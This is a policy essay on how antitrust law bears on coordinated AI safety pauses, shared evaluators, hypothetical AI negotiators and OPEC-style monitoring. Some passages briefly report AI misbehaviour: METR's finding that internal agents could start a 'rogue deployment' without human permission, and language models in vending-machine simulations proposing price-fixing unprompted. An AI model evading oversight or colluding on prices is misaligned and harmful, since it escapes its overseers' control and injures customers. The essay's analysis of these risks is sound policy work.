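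The decision limits what a defendant can gain from the rule of reason. Only benefits to competition count under that test, such as a better product or a new seller. Preventing catastrophes would not obviously count, even if it saved many lives.

The companies might not get even that far. Felstead points out that the per se rule usually applies to agreements among competitors to limit output, and that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. He cites the Supreme Court's decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, about limits on televised college football. In that case, though, the Court applied the rule of reason, because teams have to agree on some things for a league to exist, and the NCAA still lost. AI companies would find it harder to argue that they need an agreement, since each can build and sell a model without one.

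Slowing down research is also a less familiar offence than cutting production. The nearest example is from 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. The AI companies would have a more sympathetic reason for their agreement, since they would be holding back capabilities to make their products less harmful, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that did that. But both cases involve competitors deciding together how good their products should be.

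Other arguments favor the companies. The engineers feared shoddy work by individual members, whereas Felstead notes that the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mainly on people who buy nothing from the companies. These people cannot refuse a cyberattack the way a customer can, at least in principle, refuse a badly designed bridge. Courts might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The companies could also argue that common testing makes buyers trust AI and use more of it, which is an ordinary benefit to competition. That argument would help them defend a shared safety standard much more than a shared limit on the pace of development.

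### Pausing alone and lobbying together

A company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, do so openly, and hope that others follow. If they follow without any commitment, the result is at most tacit collusion.

Conditional promises carry more antitrust risk because the condition gives a rival something to accept. "We will pause if you do" is close to the message that Toys "R" Us carried between toy makers. Felstead describes a coordination scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. The antitrust risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, greater if the scheme is built around a common auditor, and highest if the labs sign a formal agreement. The features that make a pause believable, such as a firm commitment, a duty to notify and a penalty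 for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement.

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, companies that jointly lobby the government do not violate the Sherman Act by doing so, even if they want a law that would hurt their competitors. This should cover the July statement, the parts of Amodei's essay that ask for regulation, and joint requests for an exemption. It does not cover what the companies do among themselves while they wait for the government to respond, which is presumably why the plaintiffs were careful not to attack the lobbying. A judge may still admit the lobbying as evidence of what the companies intended.

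In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a private association's meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code. Many governments copied that code into law, but the Court held that influencing the association was not the same as lobbying a government. AI companies that wrote a common standard and expected legislators to adopt it later could not count on antitrust law's protection for lobbying either.

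### Does antitrust law prevent useful safety work?

Those who want an exemption argue that most of the harm comes from uncertainty about what antitrust law allows. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may want to call a counterpart at another lab immediately, but the company's lawyers cannot easily say in advance whether the call is lawful. The best example concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model to copy its abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Meserole, antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation by Chinese labs, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

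This is evidence of what lawyers fear, which may be more than courts would punish. The companies also have reasons unrelated to antitrust to keep information from each other. Even so, customers do not seem to benefit when labs cannot warn each other about a common attacker.

Coordinated delays are a harder case. Under a recent executive order, companies can voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a new model before release. If one company offered 90 days while its rivals offered 30, it would lose two months in the market. If all of them offered 90, none would be at a disadvantage, and the government would have three times as long to look for dangers. But customers would wait two months longer for every model, and competitors would have agreed on when to sell.

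Critics reply that companies can want such agreements for commercial reasons too. Take two labs that each have $10 billion a year in sales and can spend either $3 billion or $5 billion on development. A lab that outspends its rival takes $3 billion of the rival's sales. Their annual profits, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Lab B spends 3 | Lab B spends 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A spends 3** | A 7, B 7 | A 4, B 8 |
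| **Lab A spends 5** | A 8, B 4 | A 5, B 5 |

Each lab earns more by spending 5 whatever the other does, so both spend 5 and each earns 5. If they agree to spend 3, each earns 7, and customers get slower progress. Two labs with no interest in safety would gladly sign that agreement, and their conduct afterwards would look the same as that of two labs that signed because they were terrified of their own models. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that companies could be careful and stay competitive, but the phrase also describes why a cartel appeals to its members.

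Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers to entry to protect their position (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. The two requests do reinforce each other. In the example, a third lab that spent 5 could take customers from both of the others, and their agreement would soon become unprofitable. Costly rules that kept the third lab out would let the agreement last.

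Competition from other developers constrains the four defendants. Meserole put foreign models only 4 to 6 months behind American ones. If the four delayed their models for longer than that, some of their customers could switch to other developers. A long slowdown would therefore be less profitable for them and less useful for safety, which is why Amodei's plan includes coordination between governments.

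Other critics doubt that the companies would restrain themselves at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties. Ferguson's criticism that a slowdown would protect incumbents depends on the slowdown holding, whereas Karpf expects self-regulation to fail as soon as it costs money. Both outcomes are possible in the table, where an agreement would raise each lab's profit by $2 billion, and each could then earn another $1 billion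 by breaking it until the other noticed.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they accept that safety talks may have to continue until Washington provides better leadership. Many antitrust lawyers are less suspicious of the companies' motives but also see no need for an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

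The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts published in November, found little support for a congressional exemption. The most common view was that existing law can distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, but that agency guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to any test that weighed safety against lost competition, partly because *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and partly because other social goals would soon be weighed too. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the experts, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

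The lawyers who think present law is adequate are most convincing about information sharing. Companies can probably share test methods, warnings and details of attacks without much risk, and clear guidance would give their lawyers the confidence to allow it. The argument that present law is adequate is less convincing for a joint delay, because a defense under the rule of reason would still have to overcome both the per se rule and *Professional Engineers*.

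### Guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC published general guidance for companies on working with competitors in 2000 and withdrew it in late 2024 without a replacement. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several commenters, including the research organisation RAND, asked for these to cover AI safety. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when a court could judge a pause under the rule of reason. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance.

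A company can also ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but this often takes months. Another law limits the damages that registered joint research ventures face, though it suits formal projects better than urgent calls between researchers. Guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so it would not have stopped the subscribers in *Buist*, who are private plaintiffs, or a state attorney general from suing.

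The government has faced a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and the following year Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted such sharing from the antitrust laws.

### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

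A bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would do something similar for AI. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative George Whitesides, and two Republicans, Senator Jim Banks and Representative Bob Latta. Just Security's account of the bill is detailed but sympathetic. Its authors developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

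The bill would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate a delay in order to address one of six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- AI that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure;
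- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of those risks;
- weak security that creates one of those risks or that one of the four countries exploits.

A company that relied on the bill's protection in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing a covered risk. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the plaintiff has to show that the defendants' conduct was unlawful. Companies would also need reasonable internal controls on how they use what they learn from each other. If a lab heard during a safety discussion that a rival had delayed a release until March, its controls should keep that date from the people planning its own launch.

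For coordinated delays, companies would also have to notify the Justice Department before acting. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law. It could also stop a good-faith delay if it was likely to increase the risks, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

These conditions would exclude much of what Ferguson fears, but "exclusive purpose" may also exclude some honest companies. Amodei's two worries, self-improving AI and agents that escape control, are both on the list. Yet if the bill had been law in September, a plaintiff could have quoted his line about commercial advantage as evidence of a second purpose. Anthropic would have answered that the line described a side effect. If a court read "exclusive" strictly, companies would have little protection, because almost any joint delay saves its members money. If it read the word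 loosely, the condition would exclude only companies that had put a commercial motive in writing.

The bill also would not help enforce an agreement to delay. In the example of the two labs, each could still gain $1 billion by secretly spending more, and an antitrust exemption would not help the other lab detect this.

### The administration's answer

On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". In October, the administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By then the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Law360 describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver in September.

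The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, eleven days after the subscribers sued, all four defendants signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with Meta and Nvidia. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it morally binding. The accord leaves room for future laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

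The accord is a joint commitment among competitors, but it covers safety controls and does not set a pace of development, so it should be much easier to defend than a slowdown. But a president's approval does not exempt it from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, even though the companies argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. If the signatories later used the accord's evaluators to enforce a common limit on the pace of development, the White House ceremony would not protect them from antitrust liability.

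### From a waiver to a statute

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable and outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and would not let a company escape liability for harm merely by complying with the law.

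Anthropic also took some steps alone. Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Rivals could accept the June essay's offer to pause if others did, but these two steps don't depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic isn't asking for anything in return. The legal risk is therefore much lower, though by the June essay's reasoning the benefit is too.

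Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposals on state law and liability but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Anthropic hopes to raise its rivals to those standards, but on this view that would not make up for how much Anthropic speeds up the race by competing in it.

A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem. As Felstead points out, companies that stop development because the law requires it are not conspiring. They would not need a waiver, and nobody would have to decide whether their purpose was exclusively safety. But Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would remain, and antitrust courts could do little about it, because large companies may lawfully lobby for a rule that costs their smaller competitors more than it costs them, and then obey it. Congress would have to guard against that when it wrote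 the statute.

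## A common AI verifier or negotiator for rival AI labs

Until Congress passes such a statute, anyone who checks on several AI labs at once is subject to ordinary antitrust law. A few organisations already do this work, and they know things about the frontier labs that the labs do not know about each other. AI systems could take over much of the checking from these organisations' small staffs, because they can read far more of a lab's records. Labs might also use AI systems to negotiate commitments or schedule launches. Nobody has shown that a shared AI system of this kind led rival labs to collude, so the risk can only be inferred from the disputes over rents, meat and hotel rooms and from the economics of cartels.

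### Evaluators that already work with several labs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came close to being a common verifier in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote each company a private report, asked which nonpublic facts it could disclose, and published a joint report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very robust.

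With that access, METR could have told any of the four companies how far ahead of or behind the others it was. Its confidentiality rules are meant to stop this. According to METR (2026), only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its output, and staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which lab built it. METR also warns staff against confirming that it lacks access to a model, since a listener who collects enough denials can work out which models it does have.

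METR had little power over the companies. Any of them could silently leave the exercise before approving the release of its information, and could redact or anonymise facts about itself. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These concessions would make METR a poor enforcer of any agreement on safety or prices. They also make its report less useful to the public, who might want to know which of the four labs is the most careless. METR has no obvious reason to want the labs' profits to rise, since it depends on donations, though the labs do give it free model access.

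Amodei wants evaluators "such as METR" to inspect how labs train their models as well as the finished products, and he regards this as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. That would require a firmer arrangement than METR's pilot, because a lab cannot reassure its rivals if it can leave the arrangement without telling anyone.

The US government also tests rival labs' models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Department of Commerce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which they are unlikely to want competitors to have.

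The labs share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can exchange under a March 2025 agreement: flaws in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build weapons. By February 2026, members had shared collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* states that its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but the Forum has published little about how they work.

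Labs can share a jailbreak without revealing next quarter's prices, but sharing information about capabilities is more delicate. If a lab warns that its unreleased model can break into banking systems, its rivals learn about both the danger and how good the model is. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum's original description of the agreement, used the phrase "capability advances", which is broader than "capabilities of concern" and could cover much more commercial information. A narrow reading of "capabilities of concern" is safer.

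In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) welcomes the plan but calls for more explicit government oversight. The labs have a commercial interest as well as a security one, because they lose customers to cheap copies. Companies are allowed to protect their secrets, and helping each other do so is very different from fixing prices. It would be more worrying if they used the same channel to decide how to respond to a legitimate low-cost competitor.

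Rivals that use a shared evaluator can also reveal less to each other than they would by cooperating directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests the labs may have avoided unreleased models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. An outside evaluator could run the same tests on both labs' unreleased models without revealing either lab's information to the other.

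### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing

None of these evaluators can make one lab stop work because of what it found at another. Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 that would do this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
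3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, experts analyse the dangerous capability and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to make labs follow these steps. Felstead's assessment of their legal risk, from lowest to highest, is:

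| Version | What makes a lab pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying it |
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's own contract with the same auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend than a direct pact |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | Considerable, with a danger of per se treatment |

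In the mutual-auditor version, the labs all hire the same outside auditor to test every frontier model they develop. Each lab promises to pause certain work if the auditor reports that a model has failed, whether the model is its own or another lab's.

Felstead thinks this version gives the labs a reasonable argument for the rule of reason. An independent auditor that applies objective tests, with no discretion over the result, looks less like a cartel manager than a committee of the labs would. The labs could also compare themselves to the sports teams in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*. Felstead also says the auditor might qualify as a standard-setting organisation. A US statute guarantees such organisations the rule of reason when they develop standards, but this would help the auditor more than the labs, because the statute's definition excludes the companies that take part.

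The promise to pause when a rival fails still leaves the scheme exposed. As Felstead puts it, "one firm's evaluation failure suppresses another firm's output." The effect could be large. Suppose there are four labs with similar models, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing in any quarter, independently of the others. A lab that pauses only for its own failures will pause in 10 percent of quarters. If it also pauses for its rivals' failures, it will pause in about 34 percent, so most of the lost output would come from the promise about rivals.

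Separate contracts may also protect the labs less than they hope. A lab that signed alone would have to stop whenever its rivals failed, but they would not have to stop if it failed. No lab would accept those terms unless it expected the others to do so too. That could be evidence of a rim, as it was with Apple's contracts with publishers.

The auditor could avoid much of this risk by dropping the promise that rivals would pause too. Each lab would agree to stop only its own failing models, and the auditor would send the other labs a warning they were free to ignore. But similar models probably have similar dangers, and a lab that expected to pause alone would have more reason to hide a failure. For labs that want a binding joint pause, Felstead suggests changing the law on joint research ventures, which now excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow a pause that responds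 to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

### What a verifier might see

An auditor that can trigger a pause needs good evidence about a lab, and that evidence often has commercial value. Felstead identifies projected release dates and pricing plans as commercially sensitive, and notes that a competitor with access to an unreleased model could infer other market-sensitive facts. The other judgements in this table are inferences.

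| Information | Why a safety verifier might want it | Is it competitively sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | To detect a large training run | Yes, if it is recent and identifies the lab |
| Training dates | To confirm that a pause began on time | Yes, until the model is public |
| Evaluation scores | To decide whether a model is too dangerous | Yes for unreleased models, usually not for released ones |
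| Release plans | To finish testing before the launch | Highly |
| Prices and customer contracts | Almost never needed | Highly, apart from published prices |

Technical facts about a lab can reveal its commercial plans. If labs usually release a model four months after they finish training it, a lab that learns its rival finished in October can expect a launch in February. It might hurry its own model, which would be good for customers. But if it learns that no rival has started training a new model, it can safely delay its own and keep charging the same price for an older product.

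Price data is easy to rule out because a verifier does not need it to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A request for it would therefore be a warning sign in itself.

### A verifier, a negotiator and a coordinator

The five questions used for earlier intermediaries give quite different answers for three AI systems that rival labs might share. All three are hypothetical.

| | Pass-or-fail verifier | AI negotiator | Release-date coordinator |
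|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in? | Test results and computing records | The terms each lab would privately accept | Each lab's launch plans |
| What comes out? | Whether each lab complied | Proposed terms for all of them | A launch date for each lab |
| Does it advise or decide? | It reports a finding | It advises, unless the labs agree in advance to accept its terms | It decides, if the labs have promised to obey |
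| Whose gain does it serve? | The public's, if the labs cannot dismiss it | The labs', unless its instructions protect customers | Depends on who appoints it |
| How are departures punished? | With a failing report, perhaps followed by a penalty | Labs can withdraw from the deal | Rivals see an early launch at once and can respond |

The pass-or-fail verifier is the safest of these systems because it reveals the least, but even a one-word verdict can leak information. If only two labs take part, each can infer from a notice that "a model has failed" whose model it was. The lab that passed also learns that its rival has built something powerful and will probably release it late.

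Repeated questions can also leak information. If labs can ask the verifier whether a rival's computing use is above any level they name, they can start at half the possible maximum, then try a quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After ten answers they will know the figure to within about a thousandth of that maximum. A verifier should therefore answer a fixed question on a fixed schedule, and the labs should not be able to change either one whenever they like.

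Suppose an AI negotiator sets the length of a pause by averaging the lengths two labs say they want. Lab A wants four months, lab B wants seven, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to its own figure. Honest answers lead to a pause of five and a half months, but each lab has a reason to misstate what it wants. If A answers honestly, B can get seven months by claiming to want ten. If B answers honestly, A can get four by claiming to want one.

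The negotiator could instead always choose the shorter figure. Neither lab could then gain by lying, because B could only shorten the four-month pause, and A already gets the length it wants. But B, having asked for seven months, can infer that A wanted exactly four. If A chose that figure because its next launch is four months away, B has learned A's launch date. In mediator theory, private reports and private recommendations help players coordinate, but rival labs cannot hide the terms of a joint pause from each other.

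The negotiator's instructions matter at least as much as its secrecy. In the earlier example, two labs could each spend $3 billion or $5 billion on development. Their combined profit was $14 billion if both spent $3 billion and $10 billion if both spent $5 billion. A negotiator told to find the terms that both labs like best would recommend that each spend $3 billion, even if the slower pace made nobody safer. Customers aren't part of the negotiation, so the negotiator would need an instruction that protects them, such as to find the smallest restriction that meets a safety standard set by an outside party.

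The negotiator would also have to stay on the subject. Good negotiators look for trades across several issues, and labs could easily link a training pause to other business. In Felstead's example, two labs agree that one will serve companies and the other consumers, which plainly divides the market. Human executives usually have a lawyer in the room to stop such talk. Some of the language models in the vending-machine simulations proposed price-fixing by email without being asked, so a lab could not assume that its negotiator would refuse.

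A release-date coordinator would carry the most risk, because it would handle launch plans and turn them into binding dates. Suppose two labs, A and B, both have a model ready in March. The coordinator assigns March to A and June to B so that evaluators can test one model at a time. For three months A faces no new competitor, and B can expect the earlier slot next time. Customers wait longer for B's model, and A has less reason to cut its price in the meantime. An honest coordinator with too few testers would produce the same calendar as one trying to spare both labs a price war.

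Supporters of scheduled releases consider ease of monitoring an advantage. The forum proposal *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* observes that everyone can see when a lab releases a model, whereas a limit on computing is harder to check. Independent groups could track compliance from public information alone. But an agreement to delay competing products would be just as easy to monitor, and neither arrangement would need a sophisticated AI system.

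The nearest real example is the US government's review of AI models. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch in early July. HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the review is formally voluntary and that companies do not need a licence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls has made the review voluntary in name only.

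There is no sign that the government chose these dates to protect the labs from competition. The Center for American Progress, which opposes much of the administration's policy, worries instead that a president could block one company's model and let a favoured rival's through. Outsiders cannot easily rule out either abuse while the government keeps its framework secret. Labs that used a voluntary review to agree on launch dates could not claim that they were only obeying the law.

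### When monitoring supports two agreements

The detection-lag formula applies to a safety pact as well as a price pact. In general form, an agreement holds if:

δ^L ≥ (profit from cheating − profit from complying) ÷ (profit from cheating − profit after discovery)

In the development-spending example, a lab earns 7 if it complies, 8 if it secretly spends more, and 5 once its rival finds out and does the same. The right-hand side is therefore (8 − 7) ÷ (8 − 5), or 1/3, compared with 9/17 for the price pact in the original two-seller market.

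Suppose the labs are fairly impatient and value next month's profit at 0.9 times this month's. The spending pact will then hold if cheating is detected within 10 months, and the price pact will hold if it is detected within 6. Suppose also that a secret development effort normally stays hidden for 12 months, and a secret discount to business customers for 9. An auditor that reads the relevant records every month and tells the labs what it finds shortens both delays to 1 month.

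| What the auditor reads | Spending pact | Price pact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fails (12 months) | Fails (9 months) |
| Development records | Holds (1 month) | Fails (9 months) |
| Development records and customer contracts | Holds (1 month) | Holds (1 month) |

The lags are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. The labs can have a well-monitored limit on development without making a price cartel any easier, as long as the auditor does not monitor their market conduct. If it also reads customer contracts and passes on what it finds, it can support a price cartel as well as the development limit, even if nobody hired it for that purpose. An AI auditor with broad access to a lab's files could start doing this more easily than a human team, because reading the contracts too would take it almost no extra work.

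The formula doesn't include the labs' reasons for signing, so someone other than the auditor has to decide whether the limit serves a real safety purpose.

A pause also limits output, even when no price data passes between the labs. The labs' customers wait longer for better models, the loss that the subscribers allege in *Buist*. Some limits could raise prices as well. In the two-seller market, each seller normally sells 2/3 of a unit at a price of 2/3. If a verifier enforces a limit on total computing that leaves each seller able to supply only half a unit, the price will rise to 1, the level a cartel would choose. Neither seller can gain by cutting the price, because neither could serve the extra customers. The verifier would have enforced the cartel's result without using any price data. A safety limit should therefore apply to training, or to particular dangerous models, and leave labs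 free to use as much computing as they want to serve customers with models that have passed.

### What the safeguards would prevent and miss

The most reliable safeguard is to give the intermediary less information. A verifier that never receives prices, contracts or launch plans cannot leak them, and an enforcer can check this fairly easily by looking at what the labs send. But rivals could still infer a launch date from training records, and limiting inputs does not address the output lost during a pause. It also weakens safety evaluation, which can require broad access. METR's study of rogue agents required a wide view of how each company used and monitored its models, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would have the same access as an employee. For evaluators like these, it is more practical to limit what they pass on.

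Delaying reports makes them less useful for policing prices. In the last example, a lag of 7 to 10 months would break the price pact and still support the spending pact. With other figures, there might be no lag that does both, and eight months is too long to wait for news of a dangerous model. A better rule would be to send safety warnings immediately, with no more detail than the danger requires, and to hold back everything else until it has lost its commercial value.

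Averages can hide individual labs' figures, but there are too few frontier labs for this to work well. A lab could often work out a rival's figure from the average and the figures it already knows, as a meat processor could in Agri Stats categories with only two sellers.

A common vendor can also run a separate copy of its AI system for each lab, with no shared memory. This resembles METR's practice of limiting each evaluation to the people who work on it, and it would prevent one lab's secrets from turning up in another lab's advice. However, two copies with the same instructions may still give similar advice, such as recommending a late launch or a high price. If the vendor retrains the system on records from all its clients, it also recombines the data it had kept apart. RealPage's settlement restricts both training data and the data its software uses at runtime, and an AI intermediary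 would need both kinds of limit. Separation also cannot be complete in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, since the auditor has to tell every lab when one of them fails.

Enforcers could see much of this if the intermediary kept complete logs of what it received, what it sent and what instructions it had. Logs would be especially useful for a negotiator, because they would show whether talks about training pauses had moved on to customers. Labs would also be less likely to send reckless messages if they knew an enforcer could read them. But logs are less useful when each message is innocent on its own, as when two labs both accept a calendar for stated safety reasons. They would also hold several companies' secrets in one place, making them a tempting target for thieves.

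Publishing the findings would give customers, journalists and smaller labs the same facts as the participants, who would then lack the advantage that meat processors had when Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to buyers. Publication works well for completed tests and broken promises, and it puts pressure on a lab that a private report would not. But it works badly for future plans, because rivals would learn as much from a public calendar of planned launches as from a private one. The airlines, for example, allegedly used published fares to bargain with one another.

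Cryptography can let a verifier check whether a lab complied while learning almost nothing else. In one design, meters record how much computing a lab uses for training. The lab publishes a sealed code that fixes the readings without revealing them, then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed readings add up to less than the agreed limit. Anyone can check the proof without learning the total or any single reading. This would protect training schedules much better than a promise of confidentiality. However, it would not detect chips without meters, and proving that a whole training run followed particular safety rules is much harder than proving a sum.

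A proof also does not show that the agreement behind it is lawful. Labs could use the same method to prove every month that none of them had charged a business customer less than an agreed minimum. This would let them police a price-fixing cartel without revealing any prices. An enforcer would need to know which statement the labs were proving and what they had promised to do if a proof failed.

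## OPEC's production monitors and nuclear inspectors: verifiers shared by states

Competition law applies mainly to companies, so rival states can often use a common verifier to police prices without risking the lawsuit that rival labs would. OPEC's members have openly agreed on production limits for decades, and they use outside estimates to check that each country keeps to its share. Nuclear inspectors also check on rival states, but they report far less about each one, and their purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons. Proposals for verifying international limits on AI draw mostly on arms control, although some of the information they call for would be equally useful to a cartel.

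### How OPEC+ checks its members' output

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets production limits with Russia and other allies in a wider group called OPEC+. The group pumped about half the world's oil in 2025. Each member cuts or raises production from a baseline, so a higher baseline lets it sell more. According to The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates pressed for higher quotas because their capacity had grown while that of some other members had shrunk. Angola quit the group in 2024 over its production target.

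An OPEC member may exaggerate its output to win a bigger quota, or understate it to hide overproduction (Mollet and Al Muhanna, 2018, *OPEC Oil Production Data*). From September 2017, Iraq's oil ministry reported 4.36 million barrels a day month after month, with a single change of 2,000 barrels. Many members give OPEC no figures.

OPEC therefore relies on "secondary sources", outside organisations that estimate each member's output every month. They start with exports, because nearly all OPEC oil leaves by tanker, then add what the country uses at home and what it puts into storage. If a country ships 3.4 million barrels a day, uses 0.6 million and stores 0.1 million, it must be producing 4.1 million.

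Each of these numbers is uncertain. Tankers broadcast their positions but not how much oil they carry, so tracking companies assume a standard load for each class of ship. Some crews also switch off their transmitters. Saudi Arabia burns 300,000 to 650,000 barrels a day to generate electricity, depending on the season, and publishes the amount two months late. In 2016, estimates of OPEC's total output for the same month differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day.

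OPEC+ averages production estimates from several sources to decide whether a member has kept to its quota, according to Argus Media, which is one of those sources. Mollet and Al Muhanna found that many of the sources consult one another before they publish, so averaging reduces error less than it would if the estimates were independent. Suppose six estimates each have a typical error of 300,000 barrels a day. Their average has a typical error of about 120,000 if the errors are independent, but about 230,000 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

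The members also choose who estimates their output. In March 2022, MEES, an energy newsletter, reported that OPEC had replaced the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly oil-importing countries, with the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad. Delegates told S&P Global that they thought the IEA's data was biased against fossil fuels, and they resented its calls to pump more oil. The IEA said its analysis was rigorous and objective. In February 2025, OPEC+ dropped Rystad and the US government's Energy Information Administration and, according to MEES, added Kpler, OilX and ESAI. IENE's *OPEC+ Sticks to Oil Policy, Ditches US Government Data* reports that ministers had also discussed President Trump's call for more oil, though the group attributed the change to "thorough analysis" by its staff.

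None of this proves that OPEC+ removed anyone for producing unwelcome numbers. But the choice of source can matter a great deal, as it does for the UAE, which left OPEC+ in May 2026. In September the UAE pumped 3.917 million barrels a day according to the secondary sources, or 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed in May. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) gives the IEA's estimate as 4.4 million, which would make the excess about twice as large. The UAE's state oil company disputes the data but has offered no alternative figures.

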